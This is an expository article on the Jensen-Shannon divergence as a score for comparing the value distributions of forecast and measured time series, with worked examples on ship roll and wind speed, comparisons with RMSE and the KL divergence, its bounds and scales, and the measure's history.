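# Jensen-Shannon divergence as a score for comparing the value distributions of predicted and measured time series

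## Pointwise errors and value distributions

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), when they have no values in common. Engineers and climate scientists use it to judge predictions of quantities that vary over time, such as the roll angle of a ship or the wind speed at a mast. They count how often each value occurs in the predicted and measured series, then compute the JSD between the two sets of frequencies. A low JSD means that the predicted series takes each value about as often as the measured series does, though not necessarily at the same times.

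Most measures of forecast quality start by comparing the predicted and measured values at each time step. A measured series consists of time-stamped values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and a predicted series y₁, y₂, …, yₙ gives one value for each of the same time steps. The measured values usually come from an instrument, but in some studies they come from a simulation that needs more computation than the model being tested. *Predicting Ship Responses in Different Seaways* (Marlantes, Bandyk and Maki, 2024), for example, tested a fast machine-learning method against a detailed simulation of a 100-metre ship. The comparison works the same way in either case.

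A pointwise error is any error computed from the predicted and measured values at the same time step. The commonest is the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the differences, averages them and takes the root:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yₜ − xₜ)² ]

The RMSE has the units of the series, so an error in degrees of roll cannot be averaged with an error in metres of heave. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the measured values removes the units and gives the normalised RMSE (NRMSE). *Bayesian dynamic mode decomposition for real-time ship motion digital twinning* (Palma, Serani and colleagues, 2024) does this for seven motion and steering variables of a naval destroyer and then averages over the seven. A forecast that stays at the mean of the measurements has an NRMSE of exactly 1, because its RMSE is by definition their standard deviation.

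A histogram shows the value distribution of a series, which is how often the series takes each value over a period, regardless of when. To make a histogram, an analyst divides the range of values into B intervals, called bins, counts the values in each bin, and divides each count by n, the total number of values. The resulting B shares add up to 1. Shuffling a year of hourly wind speeds would not change their histogram. The values may also come from several recordings. *System Identification of a Moored ASV with Recessed Moon Pool* (2025), a study of a moored surface vehicle, joins all its measured and predicted test series. Combining values without regard to their time is called pooling.

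Studies often report both kinds of measure. *A Dataset of Dengue Hospitalizations in Brazil (1999 to 2021)* (2026), which reconstructs weekly figures from monthly counts, puts the RMSE and the mean absolute error in a pointwise group and the JSD in a group for similarity of distribution or temporal shape. The stated reason for using both is that the literature has no agreed set of measures for judging such a reconstruction.

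### Who needs the distribution to be right

Dropping the time stamps from a forecast of tomorrow's wind power, or of the next half-minute of a ship's roll, would discard much of what the user wants to know. But a planner estimating how much energy a wind farm will yield in an average year does not need them. The planner multiplies the share of hours in each wind-speed bin by the turbine's output at that speed, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the 8,760 hours in a year.

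The mean wind speed is not enough to estimate wind power. Because the power in wind grows with the cube of its speed, small changes in the distribution of speeds become larger after conversion to power, as Hahmann, Sīle and colleagues (2020) point out in *The making of the New European Wind Atlas*. Suppose that the wind at one site blows at a steady 8 metres per second, while at another it blows half the time at 4 and half the time at 12. The means are equal, but the average cubes are 512 and 896, so the wind at the second site carries 75 per cent more power. A real turbine captures less of this difference, since its output levels off in strong wind and it shuts down in storms, but estimating its output still requires the whole distribution. *Climate data selection for multi-decadal wind power forecasts* (2024) applies the same requirement to climate models, whose output planners use to look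 decades ahead. Pointwise errors would have little meaning at that range, because simulated storms are not expected to fall on the same dates as real ones.

The data that best match the measured distribution may not correlate best with the measurements over time. Luzia, Hahmann and Koivisto (2022), in *Evaluating the mesoscale spatio-temporal variability in simulated wind speed time series*, compared simulated winds with a year of measurements from 14 sites in northern Europe. The simulations came from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather, and from regional models with a finer grid. The regional models gave the better wind speed distributions, judged by the area between cumulative curves and not by the JSD. Luzia and colleagues still recommend ERA5 for studies in which correlation with the measurements is essential. An energy planner may well need that correlation too, for instance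 when combining the wind series with hourly electricity demand, and can ignore timing only when estimating total yield.

Ship designers work from frequencies of occurrence at an even earlier stage. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members write construction rules for ships, publishes a table of the sea conditions that a hull should withstand. The table, in *Standard Wave Data* (2022), is a two-dimensional histogram without dates. It counts North Atlantic sea states by significant wave height (roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves) and mean period, per 100,000 observations. Heights of 1 to 2 metres with periods of 6 to 7 seconds account for about 12,751 observations, and all heights above 10 metres together account for about 33.

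From there a designer works out how the ship responds in each sea state, weights the responses by how often that state occurs, and obtains a long-term distribution of loads. IACS recommends a design life of 25 years and an extreme load with a return period of 25 years, meaning a load that is exceeded once in 25 years on average. A time series of loads matters in this procedure because it shows how often each load occurs. In *Design loads for wave impacts*, van Essen and Seyffert (2025) say that even a perfect prediction of the load from one particular wave has limited practical value unless the designer also knows how probable that wave is.

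A related design quantity is the fraction of time that a ship's response spends above a threshold, which Gong, Siavelis and colleagues (2022) compute in *Efficient computation of temporal exceeding probability of ship responses*. In a histogram of the response, this fraction is the sum of the bars above the threshold. If a model predicts every roll of the ship correctly but two seconds late, the fraction hardly changes over a long record, but the RMSE may become very large. Marlantes and colleagues turned to the JSD because root mean square and maximum errors react to small phase errors, while designers use the predicted distribution to select their design values. They also warn that a model with a low root mean square error can predict the rare, large responses badly.

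However, the distribution leaves out some information that a designer needs. A histogram of loads does not record how long a load takes to rise, and van Essen and Seyffert note that this time can matter more than the load's peak for the vibration of a structure.

### A sine wave and two forecasts

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose the measured series is a sine wave of amplitude 1 over many whole periods. One forecast is the same wave delayed by half a period, so its troughs line up with the measured crests. The other is a flat line at the mean, 0.

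The late copy is off by twice the measured value at every step. The mean square of a sine wave of amplitude 1 is 1/2, so the copy's mean squared error is 4 × 1/2 = 2 and its RMSE is √2, or 1.41. The flat line is off by the measured value itself, which gives a mean squared error of 1/2 and an RMSE of 0.71. The flat line therefore scores better, with half the copy's RMSE, although it contains no wave.

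Comparing the value distributions reverses the order. A sine wave moves slowly near its crests and troughs and quickly through zero, and the share of time it spends below a value x is 1/2 + arcsin(x)/π. With five equal bins from −1 to 1, it spends 29.5 per cent of the time in each of the two outermost bins, 14.1 per cent in each of their neighbours and 12.8 per cent in the middle bin. The late copy has the same shares, so its JSD is 0. The flat line spends all its time in the middle bin, which the measured wave also passes through, so its JSD is about 0.49, below the maximum of 0.69.

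The RMSE of the delayed copy is largest at a delay of half a period, but it already equals the flat line's 0.71 at one sixth of a period. For a delay of a fraction d of a period, the RMSE is √2 × sin(πd). If the wave repeats every nine seconds, one sixth of a period is 1.5 seconds.

| Forecast of the sine wave | RMSE | NRMSE | JSD, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, one sixth of a period late | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
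| Copy, half a period late | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Flat line at the mean | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Palma and colleagues describe the same problem in real ship forecasts. A prediction that immediately drops to zero has an NRMSE of around 1 on their standardised data, which can be lower than the error of a prediction that follows the motion well with a small phase shift. To detect these null predictions, they add the JSD and a measure of the error in the minimum and maximum, both of which are higher for the null prediction. Weather forecasters call a version of this problem the "double penalty". Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, as a miss and as a false alarm, which favours forecasts that are too smooth.

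A shift in time leaves the value distribution unchanged only when the record is long enough to contain the whole pattern. Over many periods, the late copy and the measured wave take the same values equally often. Over a single half-period, the measured wave may have only positive values and the late copy only negative ones. With the same five bins, the JSD is then about 0.60, which is worse than the flat line's score over the full record.

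Which forecast is better depends on its use. A helicopter pilot waiting for a level deck could be harmed by trusting the late copy, which is wrong at nearly every moment. A designer who asks how often the deck tilts beyond some limit would get the correct answer from the late copy, but would conclude from the flat line that the deck never tilts.

### Pooled values and probability forecasts

Forecasters also use "distribution" in another sense, and the difference affects what a score can measure. The forecasts discussed above are single-valued, giving one number for each time step. An analyst then pools these numbers over the whole period into one distribution Q and compares it with the distribution P of the measurements, pooled over the same period. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) treats this as the usual situation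 in climate research, where the distribution typically consists of model output combined over time, space or both.

A probability forecast, by contrast, is already a distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution, stated by the forecaster, over the possible outcomes of a future event. If the event either happens or does not, the forecast is a single number, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. For a time series, the forecaster might state for each hour how likely every wind speed is. Each hour then has its own predicted distribution but only one measured value, which is too little to build a histogram from. The usual method is therefore a scoring rule, a formula that takes the stated distribution and the value that occurred and returns a penalty. The analyst averages the penalties over the hours.

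The copy of the sine wave that comes half a period late matches the measured distribution exactly when its values are pooled, but it would be very poor as a series of probability forecasts, because at almost every step it would put all the probability on a value that does not occur. A forecaster who knows the wave's amplitude but not its timing could state the same distribution at every step, with the 29.5, 14.1 and 12.8 per cent shares given above. Those forecasts would be honest and their average would match the measurements exactly, but a forecaster who also knew the timing would earn a much lower average penalty.

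The Bayesian version of the ship forecast by Palma and colleagues gives a mean and a standard deviation for every variable at every time step, which amounts to a probability forecast. But the JSD they report uses only the means, so a forecast whose standard deviations were far too small would receive the same score as one whose standard deviations were far too large, if their means agreed.

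## How the divergence is built from a mixture

The JSD is an average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. Suppose an analyst sorts a ship's roll angles into four bins (real comparisons use more), ordered from far port to far starboard. One tenth of the measured values fall in each outer bin and four tenths in each inner bin, so P = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The forecast contains only moderate angles, half of them on each side, so Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

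### Entropy and extra surprise

Information theory measures the surprise of an event as −ln p, where p is the probability an observer gave it beforehand. The surprise is 0 for an event the observer thought certain and grows without limit as p approaches 0. For an observer who expects the distribution P, a roll angle in an inner bin has a surprise of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and one in an outer bin has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.30.

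The Shannon entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of its values, for an observer who knows the distribution:

H(P) = − Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

The sum runs over the bins, and an empty bin adds nothing because x ln x approaches 0 as x does. Entropy is 0 when all the values fall in one bin and reaches its maximum, ln B, when they fill B bins equally. The measured roll angles have an entropy of 1.194 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and the predicted ones 0.693 nats. Osaki (2026), in *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions*, interprets the exponential of the entropy as an effective number of categories, so the measured angles effectively occupy about 3.3 of the four bins and the predicted angles occupy 2.

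Entropy describes the spread of a single distribution. To compare two, suppose that the values follow P but the observer expects them to follow Q. A value in bin i then has a surprise of −ln Qᵢ instead of −ln Pᵢ. The average extra surprise is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P||Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, interprets the same quantity in terms of code length. An efficient code gives short codewords to frequent values and long ones to rare values, with an ideal length of −ln p for a value of probability p. Recording values from P with the code suited to Q takes an average length of H(P) + KL(P||Q). The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the extra length from using the code for Q instead of the one for P.

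KL(P||Q) cannot be negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σ Pᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Pᵢ), which equals −KL(P||Q), is at most Σ (Qᵢ − Pᵢ), where both sums run over the bins in which P is positive. In those bins the shares of P add up to 1 and those of Q to at most 1, so the bound is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when Qᵢ = Pᵢ in every bin.

### Why the KL divergence makes a poor score

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(P||Q) averages over the measured values and KL(Q||P) over the predicted ones. In an example from Osaki, both distributions contain the same ten shares in a different order. The divergence is 0.603 in one direction and 0.403 in the other, although the two distributions are equally broad. A forecast's KL divergence is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst states the direction.

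A worse problem arises when a measured value falls in a bin that contains no predicted values. The ratio Pᵢ/Qᵢ then has a zero denominator, so KL(P||Q) is infinite. This happens in the roll example, where the forecast has no values in the outer bins. KL(Q||P) is finite in this example. If the values follow Q and the observer expects P, every value has a surprise of −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The unavoidable average surprise is 0.693, so KL(Q||P) = 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223. But KL(Q||P) also becomes infinite if the forecast produces an angle in a bin that contains no measured values.

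An infinite score cannot rank forecasts, because a forecast that misses a single gust in a year of hourly wind speeds would score the same as one that misses every storm. The usual fix is smoothing, which puts a little probability into every bin. Osaki does this by replacing each share p with (1 − λ)p + λ/K, where K is the number of categories and λ is a small number fixed in advance. The result is finite, but in a case like the roll example it depends heavily on λ. KL(P||Q) is 0.58 when λ is 1 per cent, 1.48 when λ is 0.01 per cent, and 2.40 when λ is 0.0001 per cent. Each hundredfold cut in λ adds about 0.92 to the same forecast's score.

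Adding the two directions gives a score that does not depend on the order of the distributions. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) calls this sum Jeffreys' divergence. The sum is infinite whenever either direction is, so histograms with empty bins need a different symmetric score.

### Measuring both distributions against their average

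The JSD avoids the division by zero by never comparing P and Q directly. It compares each of them with the mixture distribution M, whose share in every bin is the average of the other two:

M = (P + Q)/2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M)

M is the histogram obtained by pooling equal numbers of measured and predicted values. A bin is empty in M only if it is empty in both P and Q. Mᵢ is at least half of Pᵢ and at least half of Qᵢ, so the ratios Pᵢ/Mᵢ and Qᵢ/Mᵢ cannot exceed 2 and their logarithms cannot exceed ln 2. Both divergences are therefore finite, and their average, the JSD, is at most ln 2. Exchanging P and Q leaves M unchanged and only swaps the two terms of the sum, so the score is symmetric.

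In the roll example, M = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Each row of the table below shows how much one bin adds to the JSD, first from the measured distribution and then from the predicted one.

| Bin | P | Q | M | ½ P ln(P/M) | ½ Q ln(Q/M) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far to port | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0347 | 0 | 0.0347 |
| Moderately to port | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.0236 | 0.0263 | 0.0028 |
| Moderately to starboard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.0236 | 0.0263 | 0.0028 |
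| Far to starboard | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0347 | 0 | 0.0347 |
| All bins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0222 | 0.0527 | 0.0749 |

The column totals are half of KL(P||M) = 0.044 and half of KL(Q||M) = 0.105, and they add up to a JSD of 0.0749. The negative entries are in the inner bins, where the measured share is smaller than the mixture's. Each of these bins still has a positive sum because its positive entry is larger in magnitude.

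P and Q differ by 0.1 in all four bins, yet the outer bins supply about 93 per cent of the score, because 0.1 is large relative to their mixture share of 0.05 and small relative to the inner bins' share of 0.45. The JSD therefore gives weight to rare values that the forecast leaves out, though the weight also depends on how many such values there are. Suppose one hour out of 8,760 in a year of measured wind speeds falls in a bin with no predicted values. That hour makes KL(P||Q) infinite, but its bin adds ½ × (1/8,760) × ln 2, or about 0.00004, to the JSD. An analyst mainly interested in the single most extreme hour may find this penalty too small.

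The mixture may look like a convenient device for avoiding zeros, but it is also the reference distribution that gives the lowest result. Suppose that the analyst measures P and Q against some other distribution R. Topsøe proves an identity that, for two equally weighted distributions, reads

½ KL(P||R) + ½ KL(Q||R) = JSD(P, Q) + KL(M||R)

The last term is never negative and is 0 only when R = M. In the roll example, taking the measured distribution as R gives an average of 0.112, which exceeds the JSD by KL(M||P) = 0.037. The JSD can therefore be defined as the smallest average divergence of P and Q from a common reference R, without mentioning a mixture. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* (Nielsen, 2021) starts from this minimisation and extends it to other distances and to references restricted to a chosen family of distributions.

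### The same score as a difference of entropies

Writing out the logarithms gives a second form of the JSD. Each logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the definition becomes

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln Qᵢ − Σ ½(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) ln Mᵢ

The first two sums are −½H(P) and −½H(Q). In the third, ½(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) is Mᵢ, which turns the whole term into H(M). Hence

JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

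For the roll angles, the mixture has an entropy of 1.0182, and the entropies of the two distributions, 1.1935 and 0.6931, average 0.9433. The difference is 0.0749, as before.

In this form the JSD is the entropy gained by mixing. The gain is zero when the two histograms are identical and positive when they differ, because the mixture is then more spread out than the two are on average. Taneja, Pardo and Menendez trace the measure to this property of entropy, called concavity. The curve of −x ln x bends downwards, so its height at the midpoint between two different values of x is greater than the average of its heights at those values. In an inner bin of the example, the height is 0.3593 at x = 0.45, while the heights at 0.4 and 0.5 average 0.3565. The gap, 0.0028, is the bin's entry in the last column of the table.

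Since this holds in each bin separately, no bin can add a negative amount to the JSD, and the total is 0 only if the gap is 0 in every bin. The curve has no straight stretch, so the gap in a bin is 0 only when P and Q have the same share there. The JSD is therefore 0 only if P and Q agree in every bin.

Although the JSD can be written in terms of entropies, it can be positive even when the two distributions have equal entropy. In Osaki's example of ten reordered shares, the entropies are exactly equal, but the JSD is about 0.11 nats because the shares belong to different categories. An analyst who checked only whether the predicted series was as spread out as the measured one would miss this difference.

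### How the score shrinks as the forecast improves

For distributions that are already close, the JSD has a simple approximation:

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / Pᵢ

To derive it, let ε be the relative difference in a bin, (P − Q)/(P + Q). Then P = M(1 + ε) and Q = M(1 − ε). Expanding the logarithms in powers of ε gives the bin's contribution as

M (ε²/2 + ε⁴/12 + ε⁶/30 + …)

The odd powers of ε cancel between the two halves of the JSD, and the remaining terms are all zero or positive. When ε is small, the first term, (P − Q)²/(8M), is much larger than the rest. P can replace M in this term when the two are nearly equal. In a bin that has predicted values but no measured ones, P is zero, so only the version with M can be used.

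The factor of one eighth arises because M lies halfway between P and Q. For small differences, the KL divergence between P and Q, in either direction, is about half the sum of (P − Q)²/P. Halving the differences quarters their squares, so the divergence between P and M is about a quarter of that, or one eighth of the sum. The sum is a chi-square distance. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, found that its square root approximates their metric, which is closely related to the JSD.

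Because JSD grows roughly with the square of a small mismatch, a forecast that halves the mismatch in every bin cuts its JSD to about a quarter. In the next table, the predicted roll angles move step by step towards the measured ones. At each step, the difference is the same size in all four bins.

| Difference in every bin | Q | JSD | One-eighth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.0749 | 0.0313 |
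| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.0100 | 0.0078 |
| 0.02 | (0.08, 0.42, 0.42, 0.08) | 0.00136 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | (0.09, 0.41, 0.41, 0.09) | 0.00033 | 0.00031 |

Halving the difference from 0.02 to 0.01 divides the JSD by 4.2, close to the predicted factor of 4. Halving it from 0.10 to 0.05 divides the JSD by 7.5, because the forecast with the 0.10 difference has empty outer bins and the higher powers of ε are no longer negligible. The formula gives less than half of the true score for that forecast. It helps explain how the JSD responds to small changes, but an analyst has no reason to use it instead of the exact definition for an ordinary forecast.

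When two distributions differ very little, rounding error can make the computed JSD negative, because the true JSD is tiny compared with the entropies that the program subtracts from each other. Raj and Wiggins (2008), in *A non-negative expansion for small Jensen-Shannon Divergences*, found that evaluating the exact formula directly in Matlab returned negative values when the relative differences were around one millionth. They use a series in powers of ε instead. The true JSD cannot be negative, so a negative value in a table of results indicates rounding error or a mistake in the program.

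### Unequal weights and more than two distributions

The two halves in the definition can be replaced by any weights that add up to 1. With a weight π between 0 and 1 for the measured distribution, the mixture becomes M = πP + (1 − π)Q and

JSD = π KL(P||M) + (1 − π) KL(Q||M) = H(M) − π H(P) − (1 − π) H(Q)

The weights are unequal when the measured record is longer than the predicted one and the analyst wants M to be the histogram of all the values together. Unequal weights make the score depend on the order of the two distributions again. The score is 0.047 with a weight of three quarters on the measured roll angles and one quarter on the predicted ones, and 0.073 with the weights exchanged. In the approximation for small differences, the factor of one eighth becomes π(1 − π)/2 for weights π and 1 − π. This factor is largest at equal weights, so unequal weights lower the scores of all nearly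 correct forecasts.

Corander and colleagues tested how much the weight π matters when fitting a model by minimising the JSD. They drew samples from a distribution over ten categories with one unknown parameter, and estimated the parameter with π at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With 50 observations per sample, the root mean square errors of the estimates were 0.099, 0.106 and 0.114. With 1,000 observations, all three were 0.018. The weight therefore made some difference in small samples and no noticeable difference in large ones, at least for this simple model, whose form was known to be correct.

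The entropy form extends to any number of distributions, each with its own weight. The score is then the entropy of the weighted mixture minus the weighted average of the separate entropies. Briet and Harremoes (2008) give this general version and trace it to work by Robert Gallager in 1968. The general version could measure how much several competing forecasts differ from one another, but it would not show which was closest to the measurements.

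### Sibson, Topsøe and Lin

Corander and colleagues credit Robin Sibson with introducing the measure in 1969, under the earlier name "information radius". The name fits the definition by minimisation, in which the mixture is a centre and the average divergence from it is a radius. Sibson's interest came from biology, and in *Mathematical Taxonomy* (1971) he and Nicholas Jardine used the measure to express how dissimilar two groups of organisms are, given how often each characteristic occurs in each group. Corander and colleagues therefore suggest that the abbreviation JSD could equally stand for "Jardine-Sibson Divergence".

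Topsøe reached the same quantity independently, through the study of maximum entropy. His 1979 paper proves the entropy form as a lemma, without naming the average divergence, and dates the related identity about reference distributions to his work of 1967. He uses the lemma to show that, in a convex set of distributions with bounded entropy, sequences whose entropy approaches the maximum have only one possible limit. If two distributions near the maximum were far apart, their mixture's entropy would exceed the average of their entropies by their JSD, which would put it above the maximum. Other writers reached the formula through concavity, and Taneja and colleagues record its name there as the "Jensen difference", after Johan Jensen's inequality for concave and convex functions.

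The current name comes from Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper, *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*. The KL divergence requires Q to be positive wherever P is. To remove this limitation, Lin replaced Q in KL(P||Q) with the mixture, then added the same expression with P and Q exchanged to make the result symmetric. This sum, which Lin called the L-divergence, is twice the JSD. Lin then introduced weights that add up to 1, which in effect halved the sum, and named the weighted version after Jensen and Shannon.

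## Why the score cannot exceed ln 2, and how to read its values

The JSD cannot exceed ln 2 because the ratios Pᵢ/Mᵢ and Qᵢ/Mᵢ cannot exceed 2. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the bound this way and adds that the JSD reaches ln 2 only when P and Q have no bin in common. This is because Pᵢ/Mᵢ equals 2 only if bin i contains no predicted values, and Qᵢ/Mᵢ equals 2 only if it contains no measured values.

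### A coin toss and a classifier

A second proof also gives the maximum a meaning. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin, draws a random value from the measured series if it lands heads or from the predicted series if it lands tails, and shows an observer only the value. Beforehand, the observer gives each side a probability of one half, so the coin has an entropy of ln 2. Once the observer sees that the value lies in bin i, the probability of heads becomes

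aᵢ = Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Qᵢ)

The two ratios in the JSD are then Pᵢ/Mᵢ = 2aᵢ and Qᵢ/Mᵢ = 2(1 − aᵢ). Taking the factor of 2 out of the logarithms gives

JSD = ln 2 − [ −½ Σ Pᵢ ln aᵢ − ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(1 − aᵢ) ]

The expression in brackets is the coin's average remaining entropy after the observer sees the value. The JSD is therefore the average information that one value gives about the coin, called the mutual information. Since the remaining entropy cannot be negative, the JSD cannot exceed ln 2. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) derives the bound from this relation.

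In the four-bin roll example, nine out of ten values shown to the observer lie in the inner bins. Each of these lowers the probability of heads only from 0.5 to 0.444, which leaves 0.687 of the original 0.693 nats of entropy. The other tenth lie in the outer bins, where the forecast has no values, so the coin must have landed heads and no entropy remains. The average remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618, and subtracting it from 0.693 gives the JSD of 0.075.

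If the analyst weights the two distributions unequally, the coin that chooses between them is biased and has less entropy than a fair one, which lowers the maximum score. Corander and colleagues give the maximum for a weight π as −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π). With weights of three quarters and one quarter, the maximum is 0.562, so a score of 0.5 is closer to the maximum than it would be with equal weights.

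The expression in brackets is also the lowest average log loss of a classifier that estimates the probability that a value comes from the measured series. The log loss for one value is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the value's true source. A classifier that always outputs 50 per cent has an average loss of ln 2. *Statistical divergences in high-dimensional hypothesis testing and a modern technique* (Wilkinson and Lester, 2024) shows that the best possible classifier outputs aᵢ and has an average loss of ln 2 − JSD. The classifier receives single values without their times, so one that received whole stretches of the series might do much better.

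Any other classifier has a higher expected loss, so subtracting that loss from ln 2 gives a lower bound on the JSD. Wilkinson and Lester use this to estimate the JSD without making histograms. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions and computed its loss on another 1,000 from each. The estimates settled close to the JSD they had obtained by numerical integration. The second set is necessary because a classifier fitted too closely to its training values has a misleadingly low loss on them, which would make the estimate too high.

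### Nats, bits and square roots

Papers report JSD values on several scales. Dividing a JSD in nats by ln 2 converts it to bits, also called shannons. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the JSD, so it also depends on the base of the logarithm.

| Quantity | Maximum | Four-bin roll example |
|---|---|---|
| JSD, natural logarithm (nats) | 0.693 | 0.0749 |
| JSD, base 2 (bits) | 1 | 0.108 |
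| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.833 | 0.274 |
| Distance, base 2 | 1 | 0.329 |

The same forecast can therefore score from 0.07 to 0.33 depending on which quantity is reported, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. The function `jensenshannon` in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance rather than the divergence, with natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. A user who mistook its result of 0.274 for a JSD in nats would overestimate the roll forecast's divergence almost fourfold. ELKI, a data-mining package, has separately named functions for the divergence and its square root.

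The definition of the JSD can vary too. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound* (Sason, 2014) defines it as the sum of the two KL divergences without halving it, so its maximum is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. A reported value above 0.693 cannot be an ordinary JSD in nats, and one above 0.833 must come from base-2 logarithms or from a formula without the factor of one half. A value of 0.3 could be on any of these scales, and readers can tell which only from the paper's formula or program.

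For a single variable, forecasts rank the same whether they are scored by the JSD or by its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several variables. Suppose one ship forecast has JSDs of 0.01 for roll and 0.25 for heave, while another has 0.12 for both. The second has the lower average JSD, 0.12 against 0.13, but the higher average distance, 0.35 against 0.30, because taking the square root reduces the influence of the first forecast's poor heave result.

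### What the square root adds

The square root makes the score a metric, so it behaves like an ordinary distance. Like the JSD, it is symmetric and is zero only for identical distributions, but it also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to Q is never greater than the distance from P to a third distribution R plus the distance from R to Q. Endres and Schindelin proved the triangle inequality in 2003.

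The JSD itself does not satisfy this inequality. In a counterexample from *Lectures on Entropy*, P has all its values in one bin, Q has all its values in another, and R has half in each. The JSD between P and Q is 0.693, but the JSDs from P to R and from R to Q are only 0.216 each, a total of 0.432. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the route through R is 0.929, so the inequality holds.

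Okamura (2025) proved in *Metrization of powers of the Jensen–Shannon divergence* that no power of the JSD above one half is a metric, confirming a 2018 conjecture by Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti. The proof uses the fact that the JSD between two similar distributions grows with the square of the difference between them. If R lies halfway between two similar distributions P and Q, the JSD between P and Q is therefore about four times the JSD between either one and R. The triangle inequality allows a factor of at most 2. Raising the JSD to a power α changes the factor to 4^α, which is at most 2 only if α is at most one half.

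The triangle inequality is useful when the reference series is itself an approximation. Suppose a fast ship model has a JSD of 0.01 against a detailed simulation, and the simulation has a JSD of 0.01 against the real ship, using the same bins. Both distances, the square roots of the JSDs, are 0.1, so the distance from the fast model to the real ship is at most 0.2 and the JSD is at most 0.04. The sum of the two JSDs, 0.02, is not a safe upper limit. Okamura also mentions faster similarity searches and clustering, where the inequality lets a program skip some comparisons.

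### Two normal distributions as a yardstick

One way to judge whether a score is large is to compare it with the scores that a familiar error, such as a constant bias, would produce. If the measured values follow a normal distribution and the forecast values follow the same distribution shifted by a constant bias, the JSD depends only on the ratio of the bias to the standard deviation. The last column of the table shows the lowest error rate an observer could achieve when guessing which series a single value came from.

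| Bias, in standard deviations | JSD, nats | JSD, bits | Distance, base 2 | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.209 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.401 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.760 | 0.872 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.913 | 0.955 | 2% |

An analyst who judged forecasts by their share of the maximum score would be too lenient. A bias of one standard deviation would be a serious fault in most forecasts, yet it scores only 16 per cent of the maximum. For small biases, the JSD in nats is about one eighth of the square of the bias in standard deviations, so a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation scores only 0.00125.

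The table shows how large a bias would produce a given score. But an unbiased forecast with the wrong spread or shape can also score 0.111, so the analyst has to look at the histograms to find out what is wrong.

### Total variation and the error rate of the best guess

A simpler way to compare two histograms is to add up the absolute differences between their shares. This sum is the total variation V, which runs from 0 for identical histograms to 2 for histograms with no bin in common. (Some authors, including Sason, halve it.) V limits the JSD from both sides:

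V²/8 ≤ JSD ≤ (ln 2/2) V

The lower bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least half the square of their total variation. The mixture M lies halfway between P and Q, so its total variation from each is V/2. Both KL divergences in the JSD are therefore at least V²/8, and so is the JSD, which is their average.

The upper bound holds in each bin separately. Let ε be the relative difference |P − Q|/(P + Q) in a bin with mixture share M. The bin's contribution to the JSD, divided by M, depends only on ε. This ratio rises from 0 at ε = 0 to ln 2 at ε = 1 along a convex curve, so it never lies above the straight line ε ln 2. The bin therefore adds at most Mε ln 2 = (ln 2/2)|P − Q|. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits this bound to Lin's 1991 paper.

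The JSD equals the upper bound when every bin either holds the same share of each series or contains values from only one. *Lectures on Entropy* gives a narrower condition, that P and Q must be identical or completely separate, but the third pair in the next table reaches the bound and is neither. All three pairs have V = 0.4, so their JSD must lie between 0.020 and 0.139.

| P | Q | JSD |
|---|---|---|
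| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.075 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.139 |

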